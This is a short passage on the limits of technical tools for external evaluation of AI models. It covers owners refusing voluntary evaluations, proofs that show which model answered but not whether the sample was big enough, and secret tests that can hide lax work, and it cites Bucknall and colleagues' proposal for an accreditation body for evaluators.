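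None of these tools can make an unwilling owner take part or a careless evaluator work harder. Bucknall and colleagues observe that under voluntary arrangements, an owner who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation without consequences. A proof that 100 replies came from the right model is still valid when the evaluator should have collected 3,000. Secret tests may even make poor work harder to notice, because fewer people can see how easy the questions were. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body to assess evaluators. Such a body could inspect the evaluators' questions without showing them to the owner.
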